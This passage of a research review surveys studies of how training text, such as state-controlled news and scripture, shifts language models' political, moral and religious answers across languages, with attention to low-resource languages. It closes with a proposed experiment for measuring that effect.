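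A win rate measures how often the answers changed but not how much. The published examples suggest that some changes were large. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the model trained on 64,000 web documents both said yes. The models trained on state news both said no, but the one trained on unscripted news described a hybrid system, while the one trained on scripted news called China a democracy.

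The effect spread to other languages. It was largest for questions in traditional Chinese and Japanese, and smaller in Korean. These languages share progressively fewer tokens with the simplified Chinese of the training text. English answers also changed somewhat. A government's outlook may therefore spread between languages through shared writing. This could matter for small languages that share a script and much of their vocabulary with a larger neighbour, though the experiment did not include any such pair.

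The main results held for Llama 3.1 8B, a newer model, and when the judge rated each answer separately instead of choosing between two. The effect was weaker when the fine-tuning instructions were translated into Chinese than when they were only in English. Low-resource languages have few fine-tuning examples, so they are closer to the English-only condition.

The experiment is good evidence that state news can change a model's political values in the language of the news, even after post-training in English. Because all the questions were about politics, it provides no evidence on whether the same model would become more deferential about family quarrels or explain a recipe in an official tone.

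### Chinese and English answers from commercial models

If state-coordinated text has a similar effect on commercial models, those models should describe China's government more favourably in Chinese than in English. Waight and colleagues first tested this with GPT-3.5 and nine human raters, after publicly registering their plan. They asked the model, in both languages, 70 questions about China and 191 about other countries. To hide each answer's original language from the raters, they translated one answer in each pair into the language of the other.

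On average, 75.3% of the raters chose the answer to the question asked in Chinese as more favourable to China. For questions about other countries, the average was 52.8%, close to chance, but raters tended to favour the Chinese answer strongly for some of those questions and the English answer for others.

GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus then judged a larger set of answers from four models. The Chinese answer was more favourable to China in 68.8% of comparisons for Claude 3 Sonnet, 88.2% for the larger Claude 3 Opus, 72.6% for GPT-3.5 and 84.0% for GPT-4o. A correction based on human ratings hardly changed the estimates. For several models, Chinese answers also favoured Russia and North Korea.

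The gap grew with model size in both families. Stray biblical phrases like those from the Guarani Mbya translator may become rarer as models improve, but a more fluent model could express a political slant at least as well.

Questions from real users gave similar results. The team used 822 prompts about Xi Jinping or the Chinese Communist Party from WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and 130 from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. The team estimates that only about 1.7% of WildChat's Chinese conversations began with a prompt about Chinese politics, and that in roughly half of these the user wanted help writing something, such as an essay, rather than an opinion or a fact.

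These comparisons show that the language of the question affects the answer, but they do not establish that scripted news is the cause. Chinese citizens may write favourably about their country out of conviction or caution, and English-language news about China is often critical. Given the Llama results, ordinary Chinese web text probably explains part of the gap.

### Press freedom in 37 countries

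To see whether the pattern extends beyond China, Waight and colleagues compared 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their national language. They asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Sonnet 4,941 questions about these countries' political systems, institutions and leaders, in English and in the national language. A model judge then chose the answer more favourable to the country. The less press freedom a country had, according to Reporters Without Borders, the more often the judge chose the answer in the national language. In the countries with the freest press, the Claude models' answers were about equally favourable in both languages, while the GPT models' answers were somewhat less favourable in the national language.

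This study comes closest to low-resource languages, since it includes Turkmen, Tajik, Maltese and Haitian Creole. The team had GPT-4o translate 108 questions into each language and back, then excluded the languages it handled least reliably. Uyghur and Tibetan were ineligible because neither is a country's national language.

Waight and colleagues also repeated the phrase-completion test, the comparison of Chinese with English and the 37-country study on the newest models available when the article appeared. They report that the results held, so the slant is not limited to models from 2024. The new versions are on a companion website.

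The country comparison is a correlation, and countries with little press freedom differ from the others in many ways, including the amount of text in their languages. The six countries in the freest category are Sweden, Estonia, Norway, Denmark, Finland and Lithuania, whose languages each have 10 million to 60 million pages in FineWeb2, by Li and colleagues' count. The least free category includes Turkmenistan, Tajikistan and Pakistan. Turkmen has 238,000 pages, Tajik 688,000 and Urdu 4.8 million.

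The correlation is unlikely to come from models giving bland, polite answers in languages with little training text. A model with a poor grasp of Turkmen might fall back on such answers, and a judge would read them as favourable, but this should have benefited the United States as much as Turkmenistan. When Waight and colleagues asked about the United States and China in each of the 37 languages, the answers generally did not become more favourable as press freedom declined, although answers in the languages of less free countries did somewhat favour China.

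Scarcity of text could also strengthen the state's influence. If few people write about Turkmen politics in Turkmen, official articles will make up a larger share of a model's training text on the subject. State media would still be the cause, but the same degree of state control would have less effect in a language with more text. The published checks try several other measures of press freedom and compare against Spanish or Chinese instead of English, but none adjusts for the amount of text.

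Such a test looks feasible. Vietnam and Turkey are also in the least free category, and their languages have about 61 million and 95 million pages, more than any of the six languages in the freest group. If the slant is as strong in Vietnamese and Turkish as in Turkmen and Tajik, scarcity cannot explain much of it. However, thirty-seven countries is a small sample for separating two related causes, and it leaves out the languages with the least text.

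### Objections and the authors' replies

In the referees' reports published with the *Nature* article, one anonymous referee considered the main finding sound but unsurprising, since language models reproduce the biases of their training text and earlier studies had found political differences between languages. Waight and colleagues replied that the result was not obvious, because models share much of their internal processing across languages, and training in one language to reduce toxic output also works in others. They had also expected post-training to favour values hostile to authoritarian governments, but it had not cancelled out the influence of state media.

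This reply matters for low-resource languages because it concerns the limits of cross-lingual transfer. The Chinese results show that even large commercial models with extensive post-training can make different political judgments in different languages.

The same referee objected that the Llama experiment was unrealistic. A commercial model is trained on official news mixed with a vast amount of neutral and critical text, whereas this one was trained on a small collection of nearly uniform propaganda at the end of pretraining. Waight and colleagues answered that official text makes up a large share of Chinese web text about leaders and institutions, and that two of their three collections were not scripted propaganda. They added that instruction fine-tuning came afterwards, so the scripted news was not the last text the model was trained on.

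This only partly answers the objection. Even the highest match rate, 24%, is far below the 100% in the experiment, and the researchers warn that text late in training probably has more influence than earlier text. They acknowledge that nobody outside the companies can reproduce commercial training, and they treat the experiment as evidence of a plausible mechanism. Their case depends on all six studies together, because each one alone has other possible explanations.

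The objection is weaker for low-resource languages that developers add to an existing model through continued pretraining, because Llama 2 was given similar additional training. Turkmen also has about 19,800 state-media pages, three times the number of scripted articles that shifted Llama's answers. But these pages come from several governments, and they would be less than a tenth of the Turkmen text. A developer would need to train one model on all the Turkmen text and another without the state media to learn how much difference the state media makes.

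### When an institution is likely to influence a model

Waight and colleagues expect institutions to have the most influence when three conditions hold:

1. The institution produces a critical mass of a particular kind of content.
2. It phrases its key ideas consistently, so that a model picks them up easily.
3. The language makes up little of the training data, and most of its speakers live in the institution's country.

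Chinese only partly meets the last condition. About 71% of its speakers live in mainland China, but it has more web text than almost any other language. Khmer fits better, since Cambodia's outlets could supply most of its state-media pages. Uyghur has little text, and a very high share of it is state media, but the pages come from governments that disagree with one another, so no single institution may supply enough text to shape a model's output.

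The paper lists religious denominations among the institutions that could influence models in this way. A publisher of Fon Bibles would seem to meet the conditions easily, because it supplies most of the available text, the wording is fixed, and Fon hardly appears elsewhere. However, the conditions are a hypothesis that the team did not test on religious text. The subject matter also differs, since state news discusses the leaders and institutions that the test questions asked about, whereas few passages of scripture directly answer a modern question about money or health.

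The team also tested one case outside the media, the ages at which health authorities recommend childhood vaccines. They collected 1,128 recommendations for individual doses from 59 countries, then asked GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, in each country's main language, how many months old a child should be for each dose. The questions did not name the country, so the language was the only clue to where the child lived.

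The models gave the American age most often, in 65% to 78% of cases where the United States had a recommendation. Many countries follow the same timing, but even where official advice differed from the American schedule, the models gave the American age at least half the time.

Among the 487 recommendations that differed, the models were more likely to give the local age when a larger share of the language's speakers lived in the country. For GPT-4o, the estimated chance was about 8% in a country with 60% of the speakers and about 17% in one with 98%. This supports the idea that an institution has more influence when most of the language's speakers live in its country, and that this applies to institutions other than propaganda departments.

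Local influence can also be weak. Even for a country that is home to nearly all the speakers of its language, GPT-4o gave the local vaccination age only about one time in six. Vaccine timing is a harder test than political favour because the model must give one exact number, and American health advice is plentiful in English. But a parent who asks in her own language may follow the wrong schedule because the model learned too little from her country's health ministry.

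## How values and tone change with the language of the prompt

Models often give different answers to the same question in different languages. Comparing those answers takes far fewer resources than a training experiment, but it doesn't show why they differ. The answers may reflect the text available in a language, the opinions of its speakers, or neither. The first two are hard to tell apart when speakers wrote most of the text.

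### Survey answers

An early test covered more low-resource languages than most later tests. In *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models* (2024), Kazemi, Gerhardt and colleagues asked GPT-4o 94 questions from the World Values Survey in 21 combinations of country and language, including Hausa, Shona, Amharic and Burmese. They told the model to answer as a citizen of the country. An answer counted as an error if it missed the national average by at least half of that average. Error rates were more than five times higher in the languages with the least web text than in those with the most. The amount of web text accounted for 44% of the variation in GPT-4o's error rates and 72% of the variation in those of the older GPT-4 Turbo.

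This way of counting errors probably exaggerates the gap. An answer of 3 out of 10 counts as an error if a country's average is 2, but an answer of 5 is acceptable if the average is 8. Some of the survey's moral questions ask whether something like divorce is ever justifiable, and people in conservative countries, where many speakers of low-resource languages live, tend to answer near the bottom of the scale. The result also concerns only the amount of text in a language, not where the text came from.

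Shankar, Vedanta S P and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, looked at religion in particular. They compared five families of models with Pew Research Center surveys from 12 Asian countries and territories, in English and in local languages that included Khmer, Sinhala and Tamil. Paid translators, about 70% of them native speakers, translated the questions. For each question, the team compared the probability that a model gave to each answer with the share of people who chose it:

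score = 1 − W / (N − 1)

N is the number of possible answers. W is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability would have to move and how far along the scale to make the two distributions match. If 70% of people say yes to a yes-or-no question and the model gives "yes" a probability of 80%, the score is 0.9.

Shankar and colleagues conclude that models represent public opinion worst on religion, but their more detailed figures don't support this. GPT-4o mini scored 95.2% on non-religious questions and 90.2% on religious ones, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 94.6% and 89.9%. Both non-religious scores are identical to those they report for questions about government and politics alone. GPT-4o mini did worse on demographic questions (88.8%) than on religious ones, and Gemini did slightly worse on the remaining non-religious questions (89.5%). Religious questions were no harder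 for either model when measured by Jensen-Shannon divergence, another measure of distance.

Asking in the local language brought some answers closer to local opinion, as measured by surveys. On Sri Lankan questions, the divergence between Gemma 3 12B's answers and the survey responses fell from 0.47 in English to 0.32 in Sinhala, although a related measure, the Hellinger distance, hardly changed (0.49 to 0.47). Llama 3.2 in Chinese for Taiwan and Mistral 7B in Korean improved less. Shankar and colleagues report that local languages sometimes widened the gaps. Telling a model that it was a citizen of the country also moved its answers closer to the survey responses, so the prompt's language may work partly as a hint about where the user lives.

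The Sinhala result is a shift towards the speakers' own views. The training text could still have caused it, since Sri Lankans write most of the text in Sinhala. The result is also based on probabilities for multiple-choice answers, which are quite different from the advice a user would read.

### Moral dilemmas and votes

The broadest recent comparison of moral judgments includes no low-resource language. In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested 13 open-weight models in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. Each model reasoned step by step in the language of the question, then judged whether an action was permissible. The questions came from two English collections, a Chinese collection, and UNIMORAL, for which speakers of each of the six languages judged dilemmas separately. The team used F1 scores to measure the models' agreement with the human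 judgments.

English scored highest on both English collections. On the Chinese collection, Russian scored highest at 0.51, narrowly ahead of English and Chinese. On UNIMORAL, scores ranged from 0.75 in English to 0.32 in Hindi, with Arabic at 0.47 and the other three languages between 0.57 and 0.63. The models therefore matched Hindi speakers' judgments in Hindi much less closely than they matched English speakers' judgments in English. However, different people judged the dilemmas in each language, and if the Hindi speakers disagreed more among themselves, their judgments would have been harder for any model to match.

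Some of the low Hindi scores look like a failure to do the task rather than a different morality. Qwen3.5-27B, the best model overall, scored 0.93 in Hindi on English-origin questions about justice but 0.13 on those about duty. Random guessing on an evenly split yes-or-no task would score about 0.5. In one published example, a model gave no readable verdict in Hindi.

The reasoning differed less across languages than the verdicts did. Llama 3.3 70B classified Qwen3.5-27B's explanations by ethical theory. Utilitarianism, which judges actions by their consequences, was the most common theory in five languages, at 38% to 56% of explanations. Deontology, which judges actions by duties and rules, was the most common in Hindi, at 38%. Appeals to God's commands made up at most 3% of explanations in any language, including Arabic.

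Farid and colleagues link the Hindi result to research on the importance of duty in South Asian ethics. The evidence for this link is thin, since it comes from one model and an expert checked only 20 of its Hindi explanations. The team also tested whether the moral values that UNIMORAL's annotators reported could predict the models' choices. None did in Arabic, Chinese or Hindi, and a few did in the other languages, with no consistent pattern. On this evidence, the differences between languages mostly do not follow the speakers' values.

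One test with a low-resource language suggests that the choice of model can matter more than the language of the prompt. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) asked eight models how they would vote in Swiss referendums, in German, French, Italian and Romansh, a small language spoken in south-eastern Switzerland. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four languages on 97.9% of the votes, compared with 93.8% for Claude, 58.3% for Llama and 50% for Mistral. Mistral voted yes on 17% of the proposals in German and 82% in Romansh.

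Mistral also refused 42% of the Romansh questions, so the 82% is based on only about 28 answers. Its result more likely reflects a poor grasp of Romansh than a strong bias towards yes votes in Romansh text, which should have had some effect on the other models too. But GPT-5.4 voted yes about as often in both languages (48% of the proposals in German and 46% in Romansh), as did Claude (50% and 48%).

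However, better models may not remove every difference between languages. Waight and colleagues found that Chinese and English answers differed in how favourable they were to China, and this gap grew with model size.

### Tracing moral reasoning to pretraining text

Farid and colleagues also searched pretraining text for the models' moral reasoning. They used OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public, and OLMoTrace, a tool that finds word-for-word matches between a model's output and its training data. They traced 26,382 English answers, 6,072 Chinese answers to the Chinese collection, and 970 UNIMORAL answers in the five languages other than English.

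Only about 3% of the words in the English answers belonged to passages that matched the training text, and the share was similarly low in the other languages. About 86% of the matched text was in the step-by-step reasoning and only about 1% in the verdict. Answers that agreed with the human judgments had no more matching text than answers that did not. Farid and colleagues conclude that the model generalises from its training text rather than reciting moral judgments from it.

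The conclusion is plausible, but the low overlap is weak evidence for it. The team limited the density of matched passages to 5%, so the method may not have been able to detect much more overlap than it found. A model can also pick up an attitude without copying the sentences that express it, so finding little copied text does not rule out an influence from the sources.

The sources of the matching passages varied widely by language. More than 90% of the documents matched to English answers came from one large web crawl, compared with only 18% for Russian answers. The most frequent match for Chinese answers was a page from a student essay-writing service, apparently aimed at New Zealand. Frequent matches also included an American pastor's blog for English answers and a blog of Jesuit reflections for Spanish answers. Religious writing can thus overlap with moral reasoning even in languages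 where scripture is a tiny part of the corpus.

These pages only share wording with the answers, and Farid and colleagues warn against treating them as the cause of an answer. The counts by language are also hard to reconcile. The team reports that nearly all the documents matched to Arabic answers were in Arabic, yet eight of the ten pages with the most matches were in English. OLMo 2 was also trained mostly on English, so it is a poor guide to models that were trained on a large local corpus in the language being studied.

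### The language of the question and the language of the reasoning

A model asked a question in Chinese may reason in Chinese or in English before it answers. Earlier tests usually changed the prompt language and the reasoning language together, or changed only the prompt language. Agarwal and colleagues, for example, reported in 2024 that models' ethical reasoning depends on the language of the prompt. Li, Kang and De Bie (2026) changed the prompt language and the reasoning language separately in *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*.

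The researchers used 847 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and 1,048 adapted from the Chinese collection that Farid and colleagues also used. Nine models judged every dilemma in English and in Chinese. The researchers told them to reason about each version once in English and once in Chinese, which gives four conditions. The table shows invented figures for how often a model might find the writer at fault.

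| | Reasoning in English | Reasoning in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Dilemma in English | 45% | 38% |
| Dilemma in Chinese | 41% | 34% |

Changing only the reasoning language shifts the rate by 7 points in each row, and changing only the dilemma's language shifts it by 4 points in each column. For each model, the study averaged the sizes of these shifts, ignoring their direction.

Changing the language of the reasoning moved the rate about twice as much as changing the language of the dilemma. The average shifts were 7.2 and 3.5 percentage points, respectively, on the Reddit dilemmas, and 6.9 and 3.3 on the Chinese ones. Repeating the test with Google Translate gave a similar ratio. The shifts varied widely by model. The rate for Ernie, from the Chinese company Baidu, moved by more than 20 points when its reasoning language changed, while Claude Sonnet 4's moved by less than 3 points with either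 change.

The language of the reasoning affected a model's overall severity more than the language of the dilemma did, but changing it was no more likely to change the verdict a particular user would get. On the Reddit dilemmas, changing the dilemma's language reversed about as many verdicts as changing the reasoning language. On the Chinese dilemmas, changing the dilemma's language reversed clearly more verdicts for four of the nine models. This could happen if changing the dilemma's language makes some verdicts harsher and others more lenient, so that they largely cancel out in the average, while changing the reasoning language tends to push verdicts the same way.

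When both the dilemma and the reasoning were in Chinese, models were usually more lenient than when both were in English. The considerations that made them harsh or lenient, such as harm or loyalty, had nearly the same order of importance in both languages, with an average rank correlation of 0.88. Li and colleagues conclude that the models apply the same priorities with different severity.

The leniency does not seem to come from Chinese speakers' judgments. In the Chinese dilemmas, the writer is at fault in half of the human labels but in only 29.7% of the models' judgments on average. Greater leniency in Chinese moved most models further from the human rate. That rate is a rough standard, because the researchers derived it from answers to multiple-choice questions. They did not examine training data, so it is unknown whether the leniency comes from Chinese text.

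The instruction to reason in Chinese also described the model as a native Chinese speaker, which may have prompted it to role-play. The models' reasoning was about a quarter as long in Chinese as in English, and some models did not reliably switch to English when told to. Among those that mostly complied, the effect of the reasoning language on the Chinese dilemmas was still 1.6 times that of the dilemma's language.

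Two other models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini, could not reason in Chinese even when explicitly instructed to. If an assistant likewise reasons in English about a question in Fon, the Fon text in its training data may influence its judgment less than the wording of its answer. Nobody has tested this with the same design in languages other than English and Chinese.

### Religion in Bengali and English

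*Is Lying Only Sinful in Islam?* (Hossain, Mahmud and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest example of religious associations changing with language. Its dataset, BRAND, contains 2,417 norms from Islam, Hinduism, Christianity and Buddhism, each in Bengali and English. ChatGPT and DeepSeek generated about 70% of the norms, and two specialists in religion checked the set.

Five models had to say whether each norm was general, meaning that several religions share it, and, if not, which religion it belonged to. For 777 of the norms, the correct answer was "general". The table shows which wrong answers the models gave. The error counts are approximate and were calculated from the published accuracies.

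| Model | Errors in Bengali | To Islam | To Christianity | Errors in English | To Islam | To Christianity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 93 | 89% | 3% | 276 | 12% | 72% |
| Llama 3 70B | 188 | 76% | 2% | 30 | 43% | 29% |
| Qwen3 32B | 299 | 57% | 8% | 24 | 42% | 42% |
| Mistral Saba 24B | 24 | 46% | 33% | 72 | 43% | 39% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7 | 57% | 14% | 18 | 28% | 39% |

Islam made up a larger share of the errors in Bengali than in English for every model. The most common wrong answer changed from Islam in Bengali to Christianity in English for Gemma 3 4B, the smallest of the five models, and for Gemini. Only Gemma's change is well supported, because Gemini's Bengali percentages are based on about seven errors. Islam remained the most common wrong answer in English for Llama and Mistral.

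Most Bengali speakers are Muslim, so this pattern fits both their religion and what they are likely to write. It probably does not come from scripture itself, since Google's audit reported no language with much Quran text, and ordinary writing about fasting, marriage or honesty could create the same association. A model can also wrongly attribute to Islam a shared rule against lying without preferring or recommending Islam.

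Language also affected how strict the religions appeared. Hossain and colleagues asked the models whether a norm was expected, permitted or taboo in its own religion. Wrong answers mostly made practices look obligatory in English and optional in Bengali. The Bengali result resembles the greater leniency in Chinese, although classifying a rule and judging a person are different tasks.

### Advice on changing religion

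Models can favour some faiths even in English, where religious text is a small part of the corpus. In *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith*, Israelsen, Carty and colleagues (2026) wrote to 20 models as a lifelong member of one religion who now felt drawn to another. They asked each model 182 questions, one for every ordered pair of 14 religious and non-religious identities. GPT-5.4 rated each answer from 1 (strongly discouraging) to 7 (strongly encouraging), and its ratings agreed closely with those of six people on a sample of 28 answers.

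The study tested whether models encouraged people to join a religion more than to leave it, or the reverse. A model could encourage every change of religion, or discourage every change, and still be neutral. All 20 models favoured or disfavoured some religions. On average they favoured Catholicism, the Bahá'í faith and Sikhism, and disfavoured atheism, agnosticism and the Jehovah's Witnesses. Claude models tended to discourage any change, while the others usually encouraged whatever the user proposed.

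The amount of text about a religion does not easily explain this ranking, since far less is written in English about the Bahá'í faith and Sikhism than about mainstream Protestantism. The models also disagreed about some religions, such as Buddhism, which Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 strongly favoured but GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20 strongly disfavoured. Israelsen and colleagues suspect that post-training is crucial, because differences between models accounted for more than 35% of the variation in the ratings.

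Another 30% came from the religion, regardless of the model. This could reflect pretraining text that the models share, or real differences between religions, such as how hard they are to leave. One of Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers to a Jewish user included warnings about the Jehovah's Witnesses' failed prophecies and the psychological cost of leaving. Critics and former members write about these subjects in English, but the Witnesses' own publications are prominent in Tswana and Pedi web text. The study did not compare languages, so it is unknown whether models' answers about the Witnesses are more favorable in Tswana.

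Models seldom bring up religion when users ask for advice on other subjects. *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (2026) rated how far models brought religion into answers to everyday ethical questions and found an average of 0.084 on a scale from 0 to 1. Models mentioned religion more when the subject was grief, but left it out of some answers where people strongly expected it. An assistant that regularly brought up God when users of one language asked about ordinary family problems would therefore be unusual, though the cause might be the speakers' expectations rather than the scripture in the corpus.

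### The tone of personal advice

Won and Hu (2026), in *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*, compared two ways of getting advice suited to a language. They gave eight models 600 questions about work, friends, relationships and family from an English-language forum. In one condition, the model read and answered each question in one of 12 other languages, including Japanese and Swedish, and the researchers translated the answer into English. In the other, they told the model to respond as a native speaker of that language, but to answer in English.

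In one example, a user complained that her boyfriend always replied "I didn't mean to" when she criticised him. GPT-5.5's Korean answer suggested telling him that she hoped he wouldn't hear her feedback as an attack. When GPT-5.5 played a Korean speaker in English, it suggested telling him that they were "not solving anything" if he couldn't listen.

Overall, the answers written in other languages were more formal, more concrete and more attentive to the other person's feelings. When the models played native speakers but answered in English, they used more friendly words but gave less practical help. Playing a native speaker also made them more likely to recommend confronting the other person when they had to choose a course of action.

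Telling a model to act as a Korean is therefore a poor substitute for asking it a question in Korean. Kazemi and colleagues told the model to answer as a citizen, so their survey results are weaker evidence of what an ordinary user would see. Won and Hu also caution that their results describe ways of prompting a model and do not describe real Korean or Swedish speakers. Their study included no low-resource languages.

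English translations can also hide changes in tone. Korean and Japanese mark deference to the listener in verb endings, which largely disappear in English, so a study that relies on translations could miss a change from friendly to reverential speech in a language with similar markers. Judging the original text avoids this, but the judge has to know the language. *A Universal Vibe?* (2026) found a correlation of 0.62 between GPT-4o mini's formality ratings and human ratings of 120 texts in four languages. Agreement was strong in the well-resourced languages with Latin script and moderate in Hebrew and Russian. This is a respectable result, since people's own ratings of formality correlate at about 0.5 to 0.7, but it provides no evidence that a model can judge tone in Fon or Khmer.

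### Personality questionnaires

Many studies measure a model's character with a questionnaire made for people. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) gave models a large set of these tests in English and Chinese. Switching language raised scores on some traits and lowered them on others. The changes were smallest in GPT-5.4, which was also the most consistent model in the Swiss test, and larger in models such as Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2. Some traits shifted in the same direction in models from Chinese companies and models from elsewhere. Chinese text that all the models learned from could explain these shared shifts, but questionnaire scores alone cannot show that it does.

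Rating conversations instead of questionnaire answers produced a similar result for Japanese. *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models* (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to score English and Japanese dialogues on the Big Five personality traits, which include extraversion and agreeableness. Large differences between the two languages appeared only in a few combinations of assigned personality, role and style, such as an anxious salesperson with a rational manner.

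Questionnaires may be a poor guide to how a model behaves in any language. *ActTraitBench* (2026) reviews earlier work in which models agreed with contradictory statements and gave different answers when retested. If a model agrees more readily with statements in one language, it can appear to hold different values in that language even if its advice stays the same. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) also raises the concern that models may recognise what a question is meant to measure.

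Models' descriptions of themselves also match their behavior poorly. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) compared the two in 25 models, using realistic situations built from the questionnaire statements, and found stark inconsistencies. The mismatch might arise because human traits are the wrong categories for a model. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) tested this with a 100-item questionnaire about traits on which models are known to differ. 151 people and three model judges rated 2,500 samples of the models' writing, and the models' answers matched these ratings only on verbosity.

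*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026), however, found that a more detailed questionnaire predicted a model's behaviour within the same conversation about as well as people's stated intentions predict what they do. When the questionnaire and the behaviour came from separate conversations, it no longer predicted sycophancy but still predicted how well the model judged its own certainty. The Big Five predicted behaviour far worse throughout, so we could infer little about what a Swahili speaker would experience from a difference in Big Five scores between Swahili and English.

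Yoo and colleagues measured the assistant's direction inside the model, which avoids relying on the model's description of itself. This direction differed more from the English one in languages with less web text. To see what the directions represent, they looked for the words each one made the model most likely to produce. In 30 of the 31 languages, the top word was one such as "recommendations", "policies" or "activities". A few of these words sound official, but they appeared at every resource level, and none suggests a religious character.

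The model also fully took on its assigned role less often in low-resource languages, in 38% of its answers compared with 82% in high-resource languages. A weaker command of the language could therefore explain some of the internal differences without any influence from particular sources.

### Low-resource languages in these tests

The table lists the main tests of values or persona that include low-resource languages. It leaves out Bengali and Hindi, which some researchers call low-resource although both have a lot of digital text.

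| Languages | What the test measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hausa, Shona, Amharic, Burmese | Fit with the World Values Survey | Fit tended to be worse in languages with less web text |
| Sinhala, Khmer, Tamil | Fit with Pew surveys | Gemma 3 came closer to Sri Lankan opinion in Sinhala than in English on one measure |
| Romansh | Choices in Swiss referendums | Almost the same as in German for GPT-5.4, very different for Mistral |
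| Swahili, Burmese, Javanese and six South Asian languages | Internal direction of the assistant persona in Qwen3-32B | Less similar to English than in high-resource languages |
| Turkmen, Tajik, Maltese, Haitian Creole | Favourability to the country's government | Part of a 37-country pattern of more favourable answers where the press is less free |

*Measuring Moral LLM Responses in Multilingual Capacities* (2025) tested models' moral judgment in Swahili and four other languages, using questions machine-translated from English, such as whether one should always tell the truth. A wrong or stilted translation could change an answer as easily as anything the model learned from Swahili text.

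None of these tests includes Fon, Dyula, Bemba, Tumbuka, Chokwe or Sango, languages for which religious sites supply most of the web text. Dyula would be especially informative because most of its speakers are Muslim but its web text is overwhelmingly biblical. A leaning towards Islam in Bengali is consistent with both the likely sources and the speakers' religion, whereas a leaning towards Christianity in Dyula would be hard to attribute to the speakers. It could still have come from English, however.

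## How to measure the effect of skewed sources

Suppose a model recommends deferring to an elder more often in a low-resource language than in English, and its training text in that language is mostly scripture. The scripture is an obvious possible cause, but at least five others could produce the same gap.

### Other causes of a gap between languages

A model's answers may seem to show religious influence only because it is bad at the language. In the *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026), every model did better in English than it did on average in African languages, and Wolof had some of the weakest results. A model that half understands a question about a family quarrel may fall back on advice to be patient and respectful.

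Poor language skills are also easy to confuse with missing knowledge. In *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?*, Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) asked eight models about Igbo customs in English and in Igbo, and a native-speaking linguist marked their written answers to 59 questions. Five models wrote significantly worse when the question was in Igbo. But for six of the eight, cultural accuracy scores did not change significantly, because they were already very low in English. Someone who tested only in Igbo might have blamed the language for the low accuracy scores. One exception was Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose accuracy score rose from 0.24 out of 2 in English to 0.78 when the whole prompt was in Igbo.

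Translating the questions can create a gap too. In *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026) gave five models the 62 statements of the Political Compass, a popular political questionnaire, in English, Spanish and French, then repeated the Spanish and French tests with a new machine translation. The overall pattern stayed the same, and 12 of the 13 robust differences between languages, meaning those that did not depend on a few particular statements, held up. But some results for individual models changed. Six other differences became robust only with the new translation, and one of Qwen-2.5's scores went from slightly further left in Spanish than in French to clearly further right.

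Machine translation may be good enough for some moral research. *Moral Semantics Survive Machine Translation* (2026) tested translation between English and Polish on about 50,000 social media posts, and found that it preserved most of the moral cues a classifier needs. It did less well with slang and culturally loaded expressions, which are common in family quarrels. Translations into Fon or Wolof are probably worse, because those languages have far less text than Polish, Spanish or French.

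Even an accurately translated survey question may mean different things to people in different countries. The latest World Values Survey has official translations in more than 50 languages, according to *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025), so other researchers don't have to translate it themselves. But *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) cites a warning that the survey's value scales do not support meaningful comparisons between countries, except among advanced post-industrial democracies. Researchers disagree about how strict the requirements for such comparisons should be. According to *GYROval* (2026), Christian Welzel, who created one of the survey's main indices, rejects the strictest requirement, while others argue that ignoring it distorts the results.

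A researcher who counts only the "yes" or "no" that opens each reply could mistake a difference in how languages answer questions for a moral difference. If someone asks in Japanese "Do you not agree?", *hai* ("yes") usually means that the speaker does not agree. Huang, Lu and Cai (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, asked eight models about moral stories in six high-resource languages. They used a fixed rule to read the opening "yes" or "no" and compared it with the meaning of the whole sentence. The two conflicted in 3.3% of replies to plain questions and 31.3% of replies to negative ones.

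Limited post-training is another possible cause. A model trained on few examples of assistant answers in a language may ramble, moralise or drop its usual caution there, whatever its pretraining data contained. Finally, the judge may rate answers more harshly or leniently in one language than in another.

### Training two copies of one model

A direct test compares two copies of the same model that differ only in their sources for one language:

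1. Give one copy a skewed mix of text in the target language, such as 90% scripture, and the other a balanced mix. Use the same number of tokens and the same amount of repetition, and leave the text in all other languages unchanged.
2. Post-train both copies on identical data.
3. Ask both copies the same questions in the target language and in English.

The effect of the skewed mix is then:

effect = (skewed − balanced in the target language) − (skewed − balanced in English)

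The table shows invented figures for how often each copy advises someone to defer to an elder.

| Copy | Asked in the target language | Asked in English |
|---|---|---|
| Skewed | 0.62 | 0.41 |
| Balanced | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| Difference | 0.12 | 0.02 |

The effect is 0.12 − 0.02 = 0.10, or 10 percentage points. A researcher who had only the skewed copy would see a gap of 0.21 between the languages and might attribute all of it to scripture. But the balanced copy also has a gap, of 0.11, so about half of the 0.21 must have other causes.

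Subtracting the English difference removes changes that affect the model in every language, such as a general tendency to say yes. It can also remove part of the effect being measured, if that effect spreads to English. When Waight and colleagues trained a model on Chinese state news, its English answers changed somewhat too. If the 0.02 in the example is scripture's influence spreading to English, the full effect in the target language is 0.12. Researchers should report both figures.

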